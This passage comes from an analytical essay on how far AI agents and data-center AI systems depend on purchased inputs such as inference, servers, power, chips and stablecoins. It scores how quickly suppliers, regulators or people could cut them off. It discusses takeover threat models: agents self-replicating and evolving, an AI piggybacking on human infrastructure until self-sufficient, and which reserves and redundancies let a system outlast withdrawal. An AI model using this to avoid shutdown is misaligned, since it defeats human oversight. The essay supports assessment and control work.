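An agent that buys every decision from a model provider has the kind of dependence that Freitas and Merkle recommended as a safeguard. The safeguard is weak here because many companies sell inference. prim.sh also rents out a server with a 24 GB GPU for $1.10 an hour, and an agent could run a small open-weight model on it. The rent is only slightly more than the agent in the budget pays for inference. The agent would then have its own copy of the weights, but the model would be weaker and would still run on someone else's GPU.

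The essay compares the likely harm, such as scams, spam and wasted computing power, to that of computer viruses, and calls a catastrophe unlikely. It treats evolution as the greater concern, because agents can edit their own files and the versions that spread best would become more common, whether or not anyone intended this.

This argument is plausible for copying, which is easy for such agents, but weaker for survival, because each copy has to pay for its own inference. The essay predicts that agents will find work, partly because they can charge much less than people, and suggests free hosting, scams and donations as other ways to keep running. But the published accounts suggest that most agents would run out of money long before they could evolve much. That could change quickly if even one kind of agent became reliably profitable, since its copies could use the same method until the market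 was full.

### Borrowing people's infrastructure until it isn't needed

The strongest objection to the closure test is that a dangerous AI would not have to pass it at the start. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" for as long as it needed to. It could run on people's computers, use existing robots to build better robot factories, or use existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it was completely self-sufficient. It would not have to invent chip plants or machine tools, because they already exist.

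The website also argues that a shortage of copies would not limit the AI. Raising and training a person takes decades, but a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. The website gives a guess of about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 running at any one time in August 2025.

The objection is right that present dependence doesn't guarantee safety. Every factory started out relying on equipment from other factories, and an AI could do the same. It might not have to hide this, because if companies automate the chip supply chain for profit, as Cotra expects, people will build most of what the AI needs and sell it openly.

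But the objection doesn't show that an AI could complete the transition. The argument on the website is that humans started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilization, and a superintelligence would start with far more. Those early humans, however, could already feed themselves and raise children, and they had tens of thousands of years. An AI that runs on rented servers has much better tools, but it depends on people for electricity and has to keep its suppliers cooperating at every stage.

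How long it would have to do this is unknown. Even in Binder's model, which assumes that AI can already do all the work, building up a large robot workforce takes years. A superintelligence might find a much faster route, perhaps through biotechnology, but the website presents this as a guess and doesn't describe a route in enough detail to check. The 200,000 copies of the model would help much more with planning and research than with building things, because running more copies doesn't add machines that can do physical work.

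The objection also doesn't address whether people would notice the transition and stop it. They probably could at first, while the AI still bought everything from them, but this would become harder as the AI took over more of the work. The suppliers best placed to cut it off might also be making too much money from it to want to.

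## Extra questions for purchased inputs, with three systems scored

A system that buys what it needs can stop working even if nothing it owns has broken, because a supplier can stop selling to it. This counts as withdrawal whether the supplier chooses to stop, a court or government orders it to, or it can no longer provide the input. An analyst therefore has to go through the system's purchases one by one, as the NASA team did with the lunar factory's functions.

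### Six questions for each input

1. Can the system keep paying for it?
2. How many independent suppliers are there?
3. Who can withdraw it, and would they notice a reason to?
4. How long would it take to replace?
5. How long would the system's reserves last in the meantime?
6. Which people stand behind it?

The answer to the first question depends on prices as well as income. An agent with Automaton's budget, $500 in reserve and no income would last about 20 days. If the price of inference doubled, the agent would last about 10 days.

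The third question has two parts because a supplier can be able to withdraw an input but have no reason to do so. An electricity company can disconnect a building in minutes, but it knows little about the customer beyond whether the bills are paid. A model provider receives the text of every request, so it has a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

A supplier can also change a product while continuing to sell it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) that companies selling access to their own models can alter them at any time. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no way for customers to go back to the earlier version. An agent that relied on the old behavior would have lost an input while still paying for the service.

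The last question matters most if everyone dies, since any input that needs people will then eventually fail. Asking it can also show that several inputs depend on the same person. If one electrician maintains the power supply, the cooling and the servers, losing that electrician puts all three at risk.

### Reserves must outlast replacement

An input is critical if the system stops without it. The system passes only if its reserve of each critical input lasts longer than replacement takes.

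Suppose that ordinary trade continues and the AI on the 100 MW campus can manage with a tenth of its accelerators and power. All the power comes through one transformer, which has no spare. The reserves of chips and diesel below come from the earlier calculations, and the replacement times are rough assumptions.

| Input | Reserve | Time to replace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 46 years | 6 months | Pass |
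| Fuel | 20 days of diesel | 1 week | Pass |
| Transformer | None | 3 years | Fail |

The campus would spend three years without power after its transformer failed, but an analyst who used averages would pass it easily, because the average reserve is about 15 years and the average replacement takes a little over one. Adding a spare transformer, rather than more chips, would help. If a transformer has a 2% chance of failing each year, the spare has about a 94% chance of lasting the three years until another arrives.

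The results also depend on how much the system has to keep doing. At full power the diesel lasts only two days, so the campus would also fail on fuel.

An average replacement time can be just as misleading for a single input. Suppose replacing a supplier takes ten days on average, but the time varies so much that the chance of still waiting after *t* days is e^(−*t*/10). A 20-day reserve would run out before the replacement was ready about 14% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take a 46-day reserve.

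The rule is harder to meet for an agent on a single rented server. Once the host shuts the server down, the agent stops running, so it can't look for another. Its reserve is zero, and it stays stopped unless a replacement server is already in place or somebody else restarts it.

The analyst has to match each replacement time to the loss being considered. If one gas company goes bankrupt, the campus may be able to arrange other fuel within a week. If nobody will sell to the campus, or nobody is alive, it has to produce the fuel itself. A campus with no gas well can't do that before its diesel runs out.

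### Suppliers that fail together

Having several suppliers helps only if some of them are still selling when the others stop. Suppose an agent can buy inference from three companies, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing in any given month. If the withdrawals are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same month is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now add a 5% chance each month of a single event that stops all three. The chance becomes

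0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

Over a year, the chance of at least one month in which every supplier withdraws rises from about 1% to about 47%. (If the 10% for each company already includes the shared event, the monthly figure is 5.0%, so this detail hardly matters.)

Adding suppliers would make almost no difference. With ten companies instead of three, the monthly chance of losing them all would still be 5%. Halving the chance of the shared event would reduce the chance of losing them all to 2.6%. Looking for shared causes is therefore a better use of an analyst's time than counting suppliers.

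An agent that pays all its suppliers in one stablecoin will lose them all at once if the issuer freezes its wallet. Automaton is even more exposed because it depends on a single seller.

Shared dependencies can be harder to see when the input is model access. Three websites may sell inference under different names while passing every request to the same model provider. If that provider withdraws, none of the three can supply inference. An analyst has to trace each supplier's own suppliers until they reach a common supplier or inputs that no longer matter.

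The paths often meet at chips. Cen and colleagues found 740 companies in the part of their AI supply map that covers computing and hardware, but the relationships between them were as concentrated as if about 18 companies shared them equally. Nvidia had 165 links to organisations outside its own cluster, while AMD, with the next most, had 48. The chipmaker TSMC ranked furthest upstream among the larger suppliers. These figures count publicly reported relationships, and Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would probably show even more concentration.

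A chip maker's withdrawal would affect an AI system much more slowly than a frozen wallet would. If TSMC stopped production tomorrow, cloud companies would have trouble expanding, but the chips in their data centers would keep working. An agent that rents a small server might see no change for years, except in the price.

Software is another shared cause. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems, and found that together they depend on 11,508 packages. Early in 2026, attackers published a corrupted release of one such project, LiteLLM, and it stole cloud passwords and keys. LiteLLM lets a program switch between model providers, so a user who had installed it to avoid depending on one company could have lost access to several.

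A legal order is probably the broadest shared cause, because a government can bind every supplier under its jurisdiction. How quickly it could do so depends partly on what the suppliers know about their customers.

### What payment companies must know about their customers

For years, American banks have had to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account, as far as is reasonable and practicable, keep records of how they did so, and check the customer's name against government lists of suspected terrorists. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposal from the Treasury's financial crimes agency and four other regulators, sets out these duties and would apply similar ones to stablecoin issuers.

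For now, the law treats stablecoin issuers as money transmitters. They need procedures for verifying customers and must collect identifying details for larger transfers, but they don't need a full identification program like a bank's.

The GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins, will change this when it takes effect on January 18, 2027. It makes approved issuers subject to the federal laws on sanctions, money laundering and customer identification that apply to other financial institutions, according to a FinCEN fact sheet (2026). Some of the detailed rules are not ready. In October, the main regulator of national banks finished its rule on matters such as reserves and redemption but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

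The proposed identity checks would cover only people and companies that deal with the issuer directly. Sanneh reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026) that regulators considered a "global" duty to check everyone and provisionally rejected it as unfeasible. Many issuers deal mainly with a few large firms, such as exchanges, which pass the coins on to a much larger group of users. An issuer that meets its duties in full may therefore not know that an AI agent holds its coins.

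In August, the Treasury proposed extending liability under the act to exchanges, which deal with many more of the final users (Sanneh, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*, 2026). But in November, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on many more cross-border payments and to include cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

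A stablecoin issuer can freeze coins held by people it has no duty to identify, as long as an investigator can tell it which wallet to freeze. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders, and according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a proposed rule would require them to be able to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions. Large seizures already happen. FinCEN cites a 2025 case in which the government sought forfeiture of more than $225 million in stablecoins that it connected to investment fraud.

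### What cloud companies must know

The rules for computing power are patchier. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report transactions that could let foreigners train large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The proposal would also have let the department impose conditions or prohibitions on customers from particular countries (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024).

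*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted, though the entry relies on a copy from March 2025. If enacted, the rule would require identity checks only for foreign customers. Export controls and sanctions apply to cloud companies with or without the rule.

A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits on American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an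 American arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An A100 is rated at 4,992, so about 2,400 of them would reach the threshold. If the campus's 67,000 accelerators were A100s, providing less than 4% of them to such companies would be enough. An agent on a two-processor server with no accelerator is far below the threshold.

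A legal order can also become a shared cause. Under this rule, data centers that share workloads over a network count together towards the threshold, so one licensing decision could affect all of an operator's linked sites.

None of these rules depends on whether the buyer is a person or an AI agent. They are American rules, and other countries have their own. They make withdrawal more practical mainly by helping investigators link an account to someone they can question, or by giving a supplier a legal reason to stop supplying.

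For anyone planning a shutdown, the delay has three parts:

time until the system stops = time to notice + time to act + reserve.

A host can switch off a rented server within minutes, and the agent on it has no reserve. If nobody notices a problem for 60 days, almost all the delay comes from noticing, and identity rules can help with that. By contrast, a company that delivers over 500,000 cubic metres of gas a day to the campus knows exactly where the pipe goes. If it took a week to notice a problem and a day to close the valve, the campus's diesel would add another two days at full power, or 20 at a tenth. The campus would stop after 10 to 28 days, or sooner if someone switched it off on site.

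### Three systems scored

The table shows scores for an agent that rents a server and model access, the 100 MW campus with its own gas plant, and a self-sufficient AI population as Cotra defines it. The agent has $500 and no income. The campus has enough diesel for two days at full power but no robots to do repairs.

| System | Ordinary trade continues | People refuse to deal with it | Everyone dies |
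|---|---|---|---|
| Rented agent | **Passes only while it can pay.** Money runs out first, after about 20 days | **Fails.** The server or model access goes first, within minutes of a decision to withdraw it | **Fails.** Power or upkeep at the data centers goes first, probably within hours or days |
| Campus with its own gas plant | **Passes if it can pay and has a spare transformer.** Without a spare, the transformer is the likely first failure, at an unpredictable time | **Fails.** Gas goes first, and diesel then lasts 2 days, or 20 at a tenth of the power | **Fails.** Gas goes first, perhaps after one to three days, and diesel by about day five, or after three weeks at a tenth of the power |
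| Self-sufficient AI population | **Passes.** It can trade but doesn't need to | **Probably passes.** The first failure would be at a mine or factory that people still control, at an unknown time | **Passes by definition.** No failure should stop it |

The agent fails on matter, energy and control in every column, but its results range from 20 days to a few minutes. If it earned enough to cover its costs, the first result would improve and the other two would stay the same.

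"Its own power" is a poor description of the campus's gas plant. If solar panels and enough batteries replaced the plant, the campus's result in the last column would probably be years instead of days. The campus could then also outlast a refusal to trade, provided that nobody entered the site. The analyst therefore has to identify the energy source before giving a verdict.

Even with solar power, the campus would still need its few dozen workers. If they all refused to come in, the campus might shut down at the first fault that software couldn't repair.

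The self-sufficient population passes the last column only because Cotra defines it that way. No such population exists yet, so this row describes what an AI system would have to become. The definition doesn't settle the middle column, because a population that could survive without people might still not survive if people were hostile. Hostile people would keep the mines and power stations they controlled and might attack the others.

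Cotra said in her joint interview with Lee that milestones short of full self-sufficiency would probably matter more directly for policy. The table supports this. A regulator today is far more likely to face a rented agent or a campus, and for both, the useful information is which input fails first and how soon.

### Where two careful assessors could disagree

Suppose two assessors score the agent with three model providers and disagree only about how likely the shared event is. One puts it at 5% a month and the other at 0.5%. The first calculates about a 47% chance that the agent will lose all three providers at some point in the next year, and the second about 7%. Both could defend their figures, because few agents have run long enough to provide a useful record.

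Other disagreements don't affect the verdict. One assessor might count the campus's technicians as part of the system, while another treats them as suppliers who could quit. Either way, if nobody will sell gas to the campus, it shuts down when the diesel runs out. Assessors can avoid some arguments by first checking whether the disputed input is the weakest one.

The self-sufficient population is the hardest to score. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and people still do "some tasks here and there" in the supply chain. Nobody would be sure whether those people were essential.

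Lee's account of factory work shows how this could happen. He says a simple robot can already do 90% of the work for most tasks, as long as a person brings it a box of parts. One assessor might pass the factory because carrying a box seems trivial, since plenty of machines can do it. Another might fail it because the person also notices when the parts are wrong.

The two assessors could test the factory by sending the person home, but a short trial would miss rare problems. If a fault that needs a person occurs once every ten years on average, a one-month trial has less than a 1% chance of revealing it. A supply chain with thousands of factories would have such faults often. The assessor who failed the factory could therefore still be right even if the factory passed the trial.

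### Counting the same thing twice

Some differences between assessors are mistakes, and the easiest mistake to make with purchased inputs is to count the same reserve more than once. The agent spends about $24 a day on inference, $0.86 on its server and $0.34 on everything else. An assessor who divided the agent's whole $500 by each cost in turn would record 21 days of inference, 579 days of server time and about four years of everything else. The agent would need $1,500 to have all three reserves, but it has only $500, which covers all its costs together for 20 days.

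This mistake doesn't change the agent's weakest input, but it could hide a fatal gap in a system with more even costs. If another agent spent $10 a day on each of three inputs, the assessor would record a 50-day reserve for each, but the money would last less than 17 days. If replacing a supplier took a month, that agent would appear to pass but actually fail.

Suppliers are also easy to count more than once. The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI appears in 35 of the documents that Cen and colleagues collected for April 2026. They merged repeated reports of the same relationship within a month, but an assessor who counted every report could mistake one supplier for dozens.

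A simple check is to cross out one company, payment method or person and see which other inputs would be lost. If crossing out one stablecoin removes the server, the model access and the web domain, the assessor should record the stablecoin as a critical input and look for its reserve and replacement time.

The assessor can also check the system's history for signs that its suppliers are not independent. If three suppliers each had an independent 10% chance of withdrawing each month, the agent would lose all of them in the same month about once every 83 years. The chance of this happening in two months of the same year would be about 1 in 15,000, so if it did happen, the assessor should suspect that the suppliers had something in common.
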